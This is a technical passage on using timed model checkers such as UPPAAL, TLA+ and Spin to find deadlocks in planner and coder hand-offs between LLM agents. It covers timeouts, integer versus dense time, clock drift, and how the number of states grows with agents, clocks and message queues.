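The two clocks are equal until the coder asks, at some moment from 5 to 20 seconds after the hand-off. The question resets $y$. While the coder waits for an answer, the zone, or set of possible clock values, is therefore

$$5 \le x - y \le 20, \qquad 0 \le y \le 10.$$

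Adding the two upper bounds gives $x \le 30$. If the planner's timeout is 31 seconds, no point in this zone satisfies $x \ge 31$, so the timeout never happens. The result always arrives first and the query passes.

If the timeout is 30 seconds, exactly one point in the zone satisfies $x \ge 30$. Since $x - y$ is at most 20, $y$ must be at least 10, and the invariant allows no more than 10. The run that gets there goes as follows:

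1. At 0 seconds the planner hands off the task.
2. At 20 seconds, the last permitted moment, the coder asks its question.
3. At 30 seconds both timeouts expire.

UPPAAL explores both orders. If the coder's guess goes first, the planner receives it and is done. If the planner's timeout goes first, the planner is in Idle and no longer accepts results. It cannot hand off the task again, because the coder is not in Ready. The coder must send its guess at $y = 10$ but has no receiver. No action is possible, and the coder's invariant prevents time from passing.

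Someone who adds up the coder's two limits, 20 and 10, could easily choose 30 for the planner. Shorter timeouts are worse. With a timeout of 25 seconds, the planner can give up while $y$ is anywhere from 5 to 10, and every one of those points leads to the same deadlock. In fact, any timeout that actually happens is fatal in this variant. The coder can get back to Ready only by delivering a result, and the planner receives results only in WaitResult. If the coder works for at most $W$ seconds and waits for at most $G$, the planner's timeout $T$ is safe exactly when

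$$T > W + G.$$

The version with 31 seconds passes because its timeout never happens in the model. An engineer can confirm this with the query `E<> (Planner.WaitResult && Planner.x >= 31)`, which fails. The same check is useful whenever a model with timeouts passes, because a timeout that never happens in the model hasn't been tested as protection against a slower coder.

The deadlock matters in practice, even though a simulator that picked the moment of the question uniformly between 5 and 20 seconds would pick exactly 20 with probability zero. The model assumes that messages arrive instantly. If delivery takes half a second, the planner's 30-second timeout can expire before the result arrives whenever the coder asks after 19.5 seconds, so the single instant in the model becomes an interval in a real system. A timeout of 31 seconds leaves one second for delivery delays, and clocks that run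 at different speeds would need a further allowance.

A modeller could also remove the deadlock from the model without changing either timeout. UPPAAL allows priorities, under which a high-priority action blocks a lower-priority one that is possible at the same time. If receiving a result has priority over the planner's timeout, only the result can go first at $x = 30$. This is accurate only if the planner's real code checks for a waiting result before it acts on an expired timer; otherwise, the priority hides a fault.

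Behrmann and colleagues run into the same kind of deadlock when they try to improve their model of Fischer's protocol for exclusive access. A process may stay in its waiting location forever, so they add an invariant that forces it to leave. The model can then reach a state in which a process must leave but cannot, because the shared variable contains another process's number. In both models, the deadline applies to an action that depends on another process.

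### Removing the limit on the coder's work

Variant E keeps the planner's timeout of 31 seconds but removes the invariant $y \le 20$ from Work. This is the right model if nothing in the real system cuts off a slow language-model call. The coder can now ask its question at 25 seconds. When the planner times out at 31 seconds, $y$ is 6. Four seconds later, the coder is ready to send a guess, but nothing can receive it. The model deadlocks again, and no choice of $T$ prevents this because $x - y$ no longer has an upper bound.

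The better repair, variant F, adds one edge, on which the planner receives `result?` in Idle and moves to Done. After a hand-off the planner is always in WaitResult or Idle until it has a result, and it now accepts results in both, so the coder can always deliver one. The coder can send a result from Work once $y$ reaches 5, and it sends its guess from WaitAnswer at $y = 10$. The query passes for any planner timeout and any coder working time, because this argument depends on neither.

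If Work keeps its limit of 20 seconds, the leads-to query also passes, and the result arrives within 30 seconds of the hand-off. Without the limit, the coder may stay in Work forever. This isn't a deadlock, because the coder could still act at any time, but the user would never get the result.

The binary `result` channel makes some of these deadlocks look worse than they might be in practice. A coder that leaves its result in an inbox can return to Ready even if the planner isn't listening, so variant D would not deadlock at 30 seconds. The planner would hand off the task again and then find the old result in its inbox. This is harmless if the task is the same, but if the planner has moved on to a different task, it may mistake the old result for the new task's result. A faithful model of such a system needs to number each task and check that the result carries the same number.

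Late messages also caused faults in the protocols that Xia and colleagues checked. Their system has a language model draft a coordination protocol, then searches the draft for faults with TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+. In six of the failed drafts, a coordinating agent stopped after the expected number of messages. A failed tool call then made another agent resend its message, which no agent was left to read. The TLA+ models have no clocks, so this fault does not depend on timing.

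A planner that hands out several tasks at once also needs a clock for each. Dolog and colleagues checked a conveyor belt that originally had one timer, which started when a black box passed the sensor and triggered a piston 75 time units later. Boxes could follow each other 10 units apart, so a second black box could restart the timer before the piston had moved, letting the first box go past. UPPAAL confirmed the fault, and Claude fixed it by giving each black box its own timer. If a planner had only a single clock $x$, giving a task to a second coder would reset the clock and erase the time already spent waiting for the first.

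### An expense claim checked in 2005

Engineers used UPPAAL to check timed workflows long before language models took part in them. Gruhn and Laue (2005), in *Using Timed Model Checking for Verifying Workflows*, modelled an office procedure for paying expense requests. Each activity became an automaton much like the coder, with its own clock and a minimum and maximum duration, such as 4 to 6 time units for issuing a check. The model left it open whether people approved or rejected a request and whether they paid in US or Australian dollars, just as the hand-off model leaves the coder's output open.

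They checked the procedure for several kinds of fault:

- Every run reached the end, and no activity was still running at that point.
- Two activities that used the same resource, updating the account and filing the request, never overlapped. This was true only because of their timing, since the update always finished before the filing began.
- Two others could overlap and compete for a resource. The counterexample had the finance director signing while a transfer of funds to a US account was under way.
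- The whole procedure took less than 30 time units. When Gruhn and Laue tightened the limit, UPPAAL returned a run that took 29.

For the first of these, they used `A<> end.finished`, which is stricter than the deadlock query because a livelock also violates it. The equivalent for the hand-off, `A<> Planner.Done`, would fail in every variant because Idle has no invariant, so the planner might never hand off the task. The leads-to query avoids this by starting from WaitResult.

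### What the free choice covers

The coder's free choice has no probabilities attached, so a coder that asks a question once in ten thousand tasks gets the same verdict as one that asks every time. Xia and colleagues make the same point about the "either/or" branches that represent a language model's decisions in their protocols. Even if a particular model almost always takes one branch, the checker still examines the other branch under every possible order of the other agents' actions. The verdict also still holds if the language model is replaced, provided that the new one produces the same kinds of output within the same time limits.

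The drawback is that the search includes behaviour that may never happen. *Agentproof* (2026), which checks workflow graphs without running them, lists among its limitations that it explores paths the language model's decisions may rule out in practice. In the hand-off, for example, the coder might never ask a question when the task names the database. A modeller could add a variable for whether the name is given and let the coder ask only when it is missing. However, the proof would then rest on a claim about how the language model behaves, which only experiments can support.

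Free choice is most pessimistic about loops. Suppose that the coder doesn't send its guess after 10 seconds but goes back to Work with it, and may then ask again. The search includes a run in which it asks every time for ever. No planner timeout is long enough for that run, however improbable it is. A limit on questions solves the problem, and Vstorm's library lets the developer set one. With at most three questions, the coder works four times and waits three times, which takes no more than

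$$4 \times 20 + 3 \times 10 = 110 \text{ seconds},$$

so a planner timeout above 110 seconds is safe even if Idle rejects late results. Without a limit, the designer would have to argue that endless questions are unlikely, and the symbolic checker has no way to use such an argument.

The model must also leave each choice to the agent that makes it in the real workflow. A modeller might give the planner two locations, one for receiving a result and one for receiving a question, and let it move to either before any message arrives. The planner could then wait for a question while the coder was trying to send a result, and the checker would report a deadlock that the real planner doesn't have. Xia and colleagues found this mistake in seven failed drafts. The modeller can fix it by having both receiving edges leave the same location, so that the planner takes whichever edge matches the message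 that arrives.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* builds this rule into its language. Every branch has an owner, and the generated programs send a control message to tell the other agents involved which branch the owner took. If the coder owned the choice between result and question, the planner's program would include a step to receive the coder's choice, so the unread question that causes the deadlock in variant A could not arise.

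### Outputs that nobody listed

The coder in the model has only the two outputs that the modeller thought of. A real language model might also return text that the planner's parser rejects, call an agent that is not in the model, or send half a result with a question attached. The model has no edge for any of these. The proof holds however likely each listed output is, but it does not cover unlisted outputs, even if they are common.

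*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* has the same limit. It treats each language-model call as a function whose contents are unknown, and assumes that the function returns values of the declared type. If a call should return true or false, the proof covers both answers, but not a call that returns a paragraph of text instead.

Asking a language model to draft the list of outputs may not help much. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On a single benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language differs from timed automata, but it is easy to leave an output off the list in any notation.

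A more reliable way is to make the list complete in code. A small program between the coder and the planner can pass on anything it recognises as a result or a question and replace everything else with a failure message. It also needs a timer, so that it can send a failure message if the coder doesn't reply in time. The model then needs one more edge out of Work for the failure, and the planner must accept the failure message. The assumption that the coder produces only listed outputs now depends on a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can test or verify separately.

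Developers can also shorten the list. According to the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents do not get the tool for asking the user a question, even if their configuration includes it, except for forks, which have the same tools as the conversation that started them. In the hand-off model, this corresponds to deleting the edge from Work to WaitAnswer. Variant A then passes both queries without a timeout on the wait. A subagent that can't tell which database to use may still guess, or write its question into the summary it returns, and both count as results in the model.

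## How the verdict changes with the model of time

The hand-off with a 31-second planner timeout passed in a model whose clocks take real values and all run at exactly the same rate. Other model checkers leave time out or count it in whole steps, and the clocks of real machines drift apart. Any of these differences can lead to a deadlock in a workflow that passed, or cause a check to miss one.

A second test case is a router whose clock $x$ measures how long a hand-off takes to arrive, which can be from 0 to 5 seconds. The router then enters an urgent location, where time cannot pass, and forwards the task to one agent if $x \le 2$ and to another if $x \ge 3$. These two conditions cover every case only if time is counted in whole seconds.

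The table compares the router with two variants of the hand-off, D and F. In both variants, the coder sends a guess 10 seconds after asking its question. In F, the planner also accepts late results. In the column without time, a timeout may happen at any moment.

| Workflow | No time | One-second steps | Dense time | Clocks up to 2% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, 30 s | deadlock | deadlock | deadlock | deadlock |
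| D, 31 s | deadlock | none | none | deadlock |
| F | none | none | none | none |
| Router | none | none | deadlock | deadlock |

### Leaving time out

An untimed model has no clocks, clock guards or invariants, so it allows events in any order. In variant D, the planner can therefore time out as soon as the coder asks its question, which leads to the deadlock whether the real timeout is 31 seconds or 31 minutes. An engineer who trusts the two time limits will regard this deadlock as a false alarm.

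Variant F passes even without clocks, because it never relied on the length of a timeout.

In *TLC and RealTime*, a reply to a user of the TLA+ tools, Leslie Lamport argues that a timeout in most distributed systems only ensures that something eventually happens, and that an action that can but need not occur at any time models it adequately. He observes that engineers often think they need a real-time specification because their system has timeouts. They need one when they have to check that something happens within a specific length of time.

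Removing the planner's timeout edge from variant D hides the deadlock at 30 seconds, because the planner then waits for the coder's guess. The same mistake is less obvious in the model checker Spin. In its language, Promela, the `timeout` condition is true only when no process in the whole system can execute a statement (manual page *timeout*). Suppose a planner gives up after 15 seconds on a coder that asks no questions and delivers its result within 20. The planner may be back in Idle when the result is ready, which leaves the coder stuck. A Promela model that uses `timeout` for the planner never reaches this state, because the planner cannot time out while the coder is able to deliver.

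Deleting the clock conditions can also hide a deadlock. In the router, for example, both exits are always open once the test on $x$ is removed. A deadlock-free result for the untimed model therefore holds for the timed system only if timing can delay an action but never permanently prevent it, which is true of variant F but not of the router.

### Counting in whole steps

Integer time keeps the durations but lets clocks advance only in steps of one unit. In *What good are digital clocks?*, Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992) proved that, for a large class of systems and properties, checking a property in integer time is enough to establish that it holds when the system can change state at any real-valued time.

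The argument rests on a way of rounding, which Misra (2018), in *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics*, sets out. Choose one threshold $\varepsilon$ with $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$ for the whole run, and round every time $t$ in the run by the rule

$$[t]_\varepsilon = \begin{cases} \lfloor t \rfloor & \text{if } t - \lfloor t \rfloor \le \varepsilon, \\ \lceil t \rceil & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

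With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a run with a hand-off at 0.3 seconds, a question at 17.8 and a guess at 27.8 becomes a run with the same events at 0, 18 and 28.

Rounding in this way never reverses the order of two events, and adding a whole number before rounding has the same effect as adding it afterwards. So if $t_2 - t_1 \le c$ for a whole number $c$, then

$$[t_2]_\varepsilon \le [t_1 + c]_\varepsilon = [t_1]_\varepsilon + c.$$

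The same reasoning works for $\ge$. The rounded run therefore satisfies every non-strict bound that the original satisfied, and it passes through the same locations in the same order. The argument fails for strict bounds, because a gap of 0.6 seconds satisfies $x < 1$ but may round to exactly 1.

If a timed automaton has only non-strict bounds and the property depends only on the order of states, checking the integer runs is enough. Misra lists bounded invariance and bounded response as two other kinds of property for which this reduction works. A requirement such as "an answer within 300 seconds" is a bounded response property. The hand-off model has only non-strict bounds, and each of its deadlocks depends only on which locations the two agents are in, so one-second steps give the right verdict on all of its variants.

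Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata*, regard the restriction to non-strict bounds as fairly harmless, because one can always replace an automaton with a very slightly more permissive one to which the method applies. The simplest replacement changes $<$ to $\le$ and $>$ to $\ge$. This is safe when checking whether something bad can happen, though it may cause false alarms, as it would in Fischer's protocol, where this change broke the exclusive access.

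Replacing strict bounds with non-strict ones is not safe when checking for deadlock, because it can hide one. A router with the exits $x < 2$ and $x > 2$ is stuck at exactly 2 seconds, but if the exits are changed to $x \le 2$ and $x \ge 2$, both are open at that moment.

### Two and a half seconds

Integer time gives the wrong verdict on the original router, even though all its bounds are non-strict. If the hand-off takes 2.5 seconds, neither exit is open, and the router cannot wait in its urgent location for $x$ to reach 3. If nothing else in the model can act, `A[] not deadlock` fails. A search in one-second steps misses this deadlock because it checks arrivals only at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and the router has an exit at each of those times.

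The theorem about digital clocks still holds, because it covers infinite runs in which time keeps advancing, and the run that gets stuck at 2.5 seconds is finite. Rounding turns this run into a legal one that arrives at 2 or 3 seconds and can continue. Misra mentions the underlying limitation that a theory about sets of runs does not directly capture branching, meaning what could or could not happen next from a given state. Detecting deadlock requires this information, because deadlock is defined by what cannot happen next.

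Adding an edge from the urgent location to a new location, Stuck, and checking whether Stuck is reachable would not get round this, because the edge would need the strict guard $2 < x < 3$. In general, the stuck clock values are those that satisfy none of the guards, and negating a non-strict condition gives a strict one.

Andersen, Larsen and colleagues, in *Verification of Liveness Properties on Closed Timed-Arc Petri Nets*, call it a folklore result that continuous and discrete time coincide for systems with non-strict bounds. The router shows that the two models agree on which locations a run can reach, but not on every property. They can also differ on whether a system can be controlled. Jensen, Larsen and Srba showed in *Discrete and Continuous Strategies for Timed-Arc Petri Net Games* that, even with non-strict bounds, a controller that keeps a system safe may exist in discrete time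 but not in continuous time, or the reverse. The answers agree again if the controller can only react to an event at once or wait for the next one.

A search with smaller time steps would find the router's deadlock. Half-second steps include 2.5, and in milliseconds the conditions become $x \le 2000$ and $x \ge 3000$, with 999 stuck values between them. But a modeller who then divides both constants by 1,000 to speed up the search will miss the deadlock again. *Interval Abstraction Refinement for Model Checking of Timed-Arc Petri Nets* warns of a similar problem in discrete time, where dividing all constants by a common factor is unsound for liveness properties. In dense time, this division only changes the unit.

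The correct verdict depends on how the router's code stores the elapsed time, so the modeller has to check the variable's type. If the program stores the time as a floating-point number, 2.5 seconds can occur and the deadlock is real. If it first truncates the time to whole seconds, 2.5 becomes 2, the router works, and the deadlock found in the dense model is a false alarm.

### Lamport's clocks in an ordinary model checker

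A large practical advantage of integer time is that it needs no special tool. Lamport (2005), in *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple*, represents the current time by an ordinary variable, `now`, and the passage of time by an action, Tick, that adds 1 to it. Timers are also ordinary variables. For the planner's timeout, a countdown timer starts at 30 at the hand-off and drops by 1 with each Tick. When it reaches 0, Tick cannot occur until the planner has either received the result or timed out. This restriction replaces an invariant, and a condition on an action, such as "the timer has reached 0", replaces a guard. Because `now` grows forever, the checker treats two states as the same if they differ only in absolute time.

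Lamport's main argument for this approach is that a distributed algorithm may have any number of messages in transit, each with its own delivery deadline, which is easy to express in TLA+ but awkward in UPPAAL. *An Efficient Explicit-time Description Method for Timed Model Checking* (2009) points out another difference from UPPAAL: explicit time lets a model store the current time for later use. An agent that timestamps the messages it sends would need this.

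To compare the speeds, Lamport used a simplified version of an algorithm by Radia Perlman in which the nodes of a network find out which of them is the leader. UPPAAL's own developers helped to write the UPPAAL model, as *Real Time is Really Simple* relates, so the comparison was not against a beginner's attempt. These are four of the results for three nodes, in seconds:

| Least time between messages | Longest delivery time | Longest lateness of a timeout | TLC | UPPAAL | UPPAAL on 30 machines |
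|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 255 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 265 | out of memory | 20.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 | out of memory | out of memory |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 270 | out of memory | out of memory |

UPPAAL was usually faster when it finished, but it failed when delivery could take about as long as the interval between messages. Lamport suspected that the messages in transit caused the failures, because each carries a running timer. In the last two rows, up to 6 and up to 12 messages were in transit at once. A rewritten UPPAAL model ran 4.5 times faster on average for three nodes and 50 times faster for four, but still failed once the delivery time exceeded the interval. Lamport cautioned that this was a single example.

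The second comparison, on Fischer's protocol with six processes, isolates the effect of large constants. UPPAAL took 135 seconds whatever the protocol's time constant $K$. Spin took 0.7 seconds for $K = 2$, 142 for $K = 7$ and 2,145 for $K = 10$. The number of states rose from about 156,000 at $K = 2$ to 40 million at $K = 10$. SMV, which represents sets of states symbolically, took 62 seconds at $K = 10$.

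The machines and tools are two decades out of date, but the pattern arises because a search in whole steps visits each clock value separately, whereas a zone covers a range of them. Andersen and colleagues later found the same pattern with their discrete-time engine for Petri nets, which could outperform UPPAAL when the constants were not too large. An agent workflow that polls every half second and times out after 10 minutes has a constant of 1,200 steps.

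Lamport's method also has an exact check for timelocks, which UPPAAL lacks. Roughly, the user finds a time $\lambda$ by which all of the model's possible behavior has occurred, up to a shift in time, and then verifies that every state up to $\lambda$ leads to some state at $\lambda + 1$ or later. For the three-node examples, this took about twice as long as checking that the algorithm was correct.

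The integer-time tool closest to agent workflows may be the one for Timed Rebeca, a language for modelling actors, which are components that communicate only by leaving messages in each other's inboxes. *Timed Actors and Their Formal Verification* (Sirjani and Khamespanah, 2023) describes the language's statements for computation time, network delay and message deadlines, and a checker that looks for deadlocks and inbox overflows. The language has built-in inboxes, which an UPPAAL modeller has to build by hand. But time in Timed Rebeca advances only in natural numbers, so a model of the router would miss the deadlock at 2.5.

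### Clocks that drift

UPPAAL's clocks all advance at exactly the same rate, but the clocks of a planner and a coder on different machines don't. *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, by De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, models this drift by letting a clock advance by anything from $(1-e)t$ to $(1+e)t$ while time $t$ passes.

In variant D with a 31-second timeout, the worst case is a slow coder and a fast planner. The coder's two limits add up to 30 seconds on its own clock, which can take as long as $30/(1-e)$ seconds of real time. The planner's clock can reach 31 after only $31/(1+e)$ seconds. The result arrives first if

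$$\frac{30}{1-e} < \frac{31}{1+e}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 30(1+e) < 31(1-e),$$

which gives $e < 1/61$, or about 1.6%. Ordinary computer clocks are much better than that. The tolerance shrinks, however, if the limits grow and the margin does not. For a timeout $T$ and a worst case $B$ it is $(T-B)/(T+B)$, so a coder with an hour to work and a planner that waits one second longer can tolerate an error of only 0.014%.

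A pause is more likely than drift to use up a one-second margin. Agent programs typically run a loop that reads the clock, checks which conditions hold and then acts, and a condition may have changed by the time the program acts on it. De Wulf and colleagues report a bound for a controller of this kind. If one pass through the loop takes at most $\Delta_L$ and the clock updates at least every $\Delta_P$, and drift is negligible, it suffices to verify a model in which every time limit is looser by some $\Delta$ with

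$$\Delta > 3\Delta_L + 4\Delta_P.$$

A loop of 0.1 seconds and a clock that updates every 0.01 seconds require a $\Delta$ above 0.34, slightly more than the hand-off tolerates. Loosening all its limits by $\Delta$ lets the coder take $30 + 2\Delta$ seconds and the planner give up after $31 - \Delta$, so the timeout is safe only for $\Delta < 1/3$. The bound is cautious, so the real system might still work, but a planner timeout of 32 seconds would make the hand-off safe at the required $\Delta$.

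As Bouyer, Markey and Sankur note in *Robustness in Timed Automata*, UPPAAL can check a margin like this without new theory if the engineer fixes its size in advance. With tenths of a second as the unit and $\Delta = 0.3$ seconds, the coder's limits become 203 and 103, and the planner's timeout can happen as early as 307. The limits add up to 306, which is below 307, so the model passes. With $\Delta = 0.4$ seconds, the limits add up to 308 but the timeout can happen as early as 306, so the model fails.

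Widening the guards can introduce deadlocks, but it can also remove them. For instance, a $\Delta$ of half a second closes the router's gap between 2 and 3. Research on widened guards is mostly about whether a system can reach a bad state, so the engineer should name that state in the query, as in `A[] not (Planner.Idle && Coder.WaitAnswer)`, rather than rely on `deadlock`.

Small errors can also add up. Anuj Puri showed that some timed automata reach new states under any clock drift, however small. Bouyer, Markey and Sankur give an example with a loop in which loosening the guards by $\Delta$ allows one clock's value to be $2\Delta$ lower on each round than on the last. The value starts at 1, and an otherwise unreachable location becomes reachable when it gets close to 0. With $\Delta = 0.01$, that takes about 50 rounds.

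Clock drift does not accumulate in the hand-off because each new task resets both clocks. It does accumulate between two agents that each act every 10 seconds by their own clocks. If the clock rates differ by 0.01%, the offset between the agents shifts by a millisecond per round, or 5 seconds after about 14 hours. In a model with perfect clocks and exact periods, the offset never changes.

De Wulf and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether some positive margin keeps a system out of its bad states. Infinitesimal drift and infinitesimally looser guards make the same states reachable, so one computation covers both. The algorithm does not calculate how large the margin is. Finding the exact limit is harder because, according to *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (2010), no algorithm can solve the general problem with an unknown parameter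 for models with three or more clocks. The method for infinitesimal margins is also impractical because it must build a partition of the clock values that grows exponentially. When Bouyer, Markey and Sankur surveyed the field, nobody had developed an efficient version.

Their survey also covers the opposite approach, tightening the guards so that a slightly inaccurate implementation still keeps to the original limits. If a tool accepts a confirmation only between 5 and 10 seconds after a request, the agent could aim for 5.5 to 9.5 seconds. Tightening can itself cause a deadlock. In one of their examples, the wait in one location must grow every round by the total tightening but can never exceed 1 time unit, so if the total is 0.01, the automaton gets stuck after about a hundred rounds. More recent work, including *Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024), treats some guards as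 exact and others as subject to error, which would suit a workflow where some agents share a machine and others don't.

### Choosing a model for a timeout

Many agent timeouts exist only to prevent endless waiting, and their lengths are guesses. An untimed model in which a timeout can fire at any moment suits these timeouts best, and it is a good first check for other workflows too. If the check finds a deadlock, the counterexample shows which early timeout causes it. The designer can then change the protocol so that the timeout does no harm, as variant F does by accepting late results, or decide to rely on the timing values.

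A workflow needs a dense-time model if its correctness depends on the actual values of its time limits. This is the case when one limit has to outlast another, as in variant D, when the workflow promises an answer by a deadline, or when the code uses elapsed time to decide what to do next, as the router does. For agents on separate machines, the engineer should repeat the check with the limits loosened by enough to cover message delivery and the longest pause the machines are likely to have.

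Integer time fits a limit that the program itself counts, such as five polls or a number of whole seconds, if one step of the model matches one step of the program. It fits poorly when agents keep their own time, because it makes them all act on the ticks of a common clock. Periodic jobs that run for days on separate machines need an explicit model of clock drift, or a protocol in which a message from one agent restarts the other's timer before the error builds up.

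## Why the number of states grows with agents, clocks and messages

The two-agent hand-off is small enough to write out on paper because the planner and the coder have three locations each, which makes nine combinations. Each added pair multiplies the number of combinations by nine, since every combination of one pair can occur with every combination of the others. Two pairs have 81 combinations, three have 729 and ten have about 3.5 billion.

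Many of these combinations never occur. In variant D with a 31-second planner timeout, a single pair reaches only four of its nine combinations: Idle with Ready, WaitResult with Work, WaitResult with WaitAnswer, and Done with Ready. Three such pairs reach 64 and ten reach about a million, so the growth is slower but still exponential.

If the pairs of agents share nothing, the engineer can check one pair and apply the result to all. Pairs that edit the same files or report to the same supervisor can block one another, so the checker has to search the combinations of their states.

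### Regions and zones

Each combination of locations can occur with many different clock values. Alur and Dill, in *A theory of timed automata*, divided these values into finitely many regions, so that all the values in one region allow the same sequences of actions. A region records three things:

- the whole-number part of each clock, or just the fact that the clock has passed the largest constant with which the model compares it;
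- whether each clock is exactly at a whole number;
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

The fractional parts determine which clock reaches its next whole number first. At $x = 3.2$ and $y = 7.6$ it is $y$, whereas at $x = 3.6$ and $y = 7.2$ it is $x$. For $n$ clocks with largest constants $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the number of regions is at most

$$n! \cdot 2^n \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{n} (2c_i + 2).$$

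A clock with largest constant $c$ can be at one of $c+1$ whole numbers, in one of the $c$ gaps between them, or beyond $c$, which makes $2c+2$ possibilities. The factor $n! \cdot 2^n$ allows for every order of the fractional parts, including ties. In variant D the largest constants are 31 for the planner's clock and 20 for the coder's:

| Pairs | Location combinations | Clocks | Bound on regions |
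|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 21,504 |
| 2 | 81 | 4 | about 2.8 billion |
| 3 | 729 | 6 | about $9 \times 10^{14}$ |

The bound applies to each combination of locations separately, so the last two columns do not include the factor of 9, 81 or 729.

These upper bounds are fairly loose. Alur and Dill draw all 28 regions for two clocks with constants 2 and 1, while the formula gives 192. For one planner and one coder, the exact number of regions is 3,928. The two clocks have $64 \times 42 = 2{,}688$ combinations of whole numbers and gaps, and the order of the fractional parts matters only in the $31 \times 20 = 620$ combinations where both clocks are in a gap. Each of those splits into three regions, which adds 1,240 to the total.

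UPPAAL's zones are much coarser than regions. Searching variant D by hand produces five symbolic states. The first three reachable combinations have one each, and Done with Ready has two because the result can arrive with or without a question before it. The number of symbolic states doesn't depend on the unit of time. If the modeller writes the same limits in milliseconds, the bound on regions rises from 21,504 to about 20 billion, but the search still produces five.

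*Checking Timed Bisimilarity with Virtual Clocks* (Lieb, Lochau and colleagues, 2024) describes zones as more economical than regions "on average", so they may not be in some cases. In the experience of Bouyer and colleagues, widening usually keeps the number of zones for each combination of locations small, and the main bottleneck is the number of combinations. This suggests that adding agents is usually a bigger problem than adding clocks. Their experience applies less fully to deadlock queries, because UPPAAL cannot use its coarsest widening for them.

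### The worst case

Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, and that every other problem solvable within such a limit translates efficiently into it. A checker that was fast on every timed automaton would therefore give a fast method for all of these problems, including those in NP, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

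The modest memory requirement helps little in practice, because UPPAAL stores the symbolic states it has found to avoid exploring them again. This saves time but can exhaust the memory, as happened in Lamport's comparison. A single region takes little space to write down, so a program could explore the regions by keeping only the current one and a count of its steps, but it would return to the same regions over and over.

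PSPACE-completeness describes the difficulty of checking the hardest models of each size, so a particular workflow may still be easy to check. It also doesn't establish a number of agents at which the search must fail.

### Timers that start in different orders

Suppose a planner has handed tasks to two coders. The first resets clock $x$ when it starts work, and the second resets clock $y$. Once both are working, $x \ge y$ if the first coder started first, and $y \ge x$ if the second did. A checker without clocks has a single state for both cases, but UPPAAL has two symbolic states because neither zone contains the other.

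*Partial Order Reduction for Timed Systems* (Rajanbabu, 2021) uses a similar pair of automata to explain why large timed networks are harder to search than untimed ones. If $n$ agents can start their timers in any order, the same combination of locations can have $n!$ zones, which is 120 for five agents and about 3.6 million for ten. Including the stages at which only some of the ten have started, the total is 9,864,101 symbolic states, compared with 1,024 states without clocks.

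How much this problem affects a workflow with ten agents depends on how many timers run at once and whether they start separately. If one broadcast starts all ten timers at the same instant, the clocks are equal and there is only one zone. Inactive clocks don't add zones, since UPPAAL ignores their values. A planner that gives out ten tasks in turn, and waits for each result before giving out the next, therefore has only a few clocks running at any time.

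*Revisiting local time semantics for networks of timed automata* (Govind, Herbreteau and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 2006 result that the union of all the zones reached by reordering the same actions is itself a zone, so a single zone can represent them all. In the example with ten coders, the union of the 3.6 million zones is the set of all non-negative clock values. The first algorithm to use this result merged the zones only after exploring every order, and it worked only for automata without loops, which rules out workflows that retry failed tasks.

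### Skipping equivalent orders

Model checkers for untimed systems, such as Spin, can avoid exploring every order of steps by using a standard method called partial-order reduction. If two agents take steps that involve no common automaton, both orders lead to the same state, so the checker can follow one and skip the other. For ten independent steps, it may need to explore only one order instead of 3.6 million.

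The method relies on diamonds in the search, where two paths separate at one state and meet again two steps later. Hansen, Lin and colleagues identify the loss of these diamonds as a major obstacle for timed systems in *Diamonds Are a Girl's Best Friend*. With the two coders above, the paths never meet again because each ends in a different zone.

Shared time can make one of the orders impossible. Suppose one agent must acknowledge a task within 1 second, and another cannot start a search until 2 seconds have passed. The acknowledgement must then come before the search, even though the agents exchange no messages. A checker that tried only the search first would never find the acknowledgement.

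One remedy, called local-time semantics, is to give each automaton its own time. One agent's time can advance while another's stands still, and two agents have to agree on the time only when they communicate. The second agent can then start its search at 2 seconds while the first is still at 0, and the first can acknowledge its task afterwards. Either order of these two actions is possible, and both lead to the same set of clock values. Only runs that end with all agents at the same time count, so the method still correctly determines which locations are reachable.

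The search may never finish, because one agent's local time can run arbitrarily far ahead of another's, and this creates infinitely many zones. Govind and colleagues make the search finite by comparing only those clock values at which all the agents' local times are equal. On some examples, their search was about ten times smaller than the usual one. However, the comparison discards information that partial-order reduction needs.

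In an example from Rajanbabu, a search reaches the same locations twice, and no clock has been reset. Agent A's local time is at least 9 on the first visit and at least 3 on the second. Agent B's is at least 10 on both. On either visit, the two local times can be equal at any value from 10 up, so the checker discards the second visit as a repetition. But if A has an action that it must take before time 5, it can do so only on the second visit. A full search still finds this action by letting A act before B. Partial-order reduction may have skipped that order on the assumption that A could still act later.

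A better comparison cannot solve this in general. Bouyer and colleagues report a proof that no finite abstraction of the local-time semantics is compatible with partial-order reduction for all timed automata. Some restricted classes do have one. Rajanbabu obtains a finite search for networks in which every run can be rearranged so that the agents' local times never differ by more than a fixed amount. Some client-server networks meet this condition. A planner that serves several coders has a similar structure, but that does not guarantee that it meets the condition. Even deciding whether every run can be rearranged to keep all the local times equal is PSPACE-complete, although some simpler conditions guarantee that it can. The implementation is a prototype in TChecker, an open-source model checker for timed automata.

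All of these methods check whether locations can be reached, so an engineer looking for a deadlock would again have to name the stuck combination of locations in the query.

### Messages in queues

Agents that leave messages in inboxes add another factor, because the contents of every inbox are part of the state. If a queue holds up to three messages and there are four types of message, it has

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 = 85$$

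possible contents. Five such queues have $85^5$ combinations, or about 4.4 billion, before the search considers any location or clock. If the order of messages in a queue doesn't matter, the modeller can store just the number of each type. This reduces 85 to 35 and the total for five queues to about 53 million.

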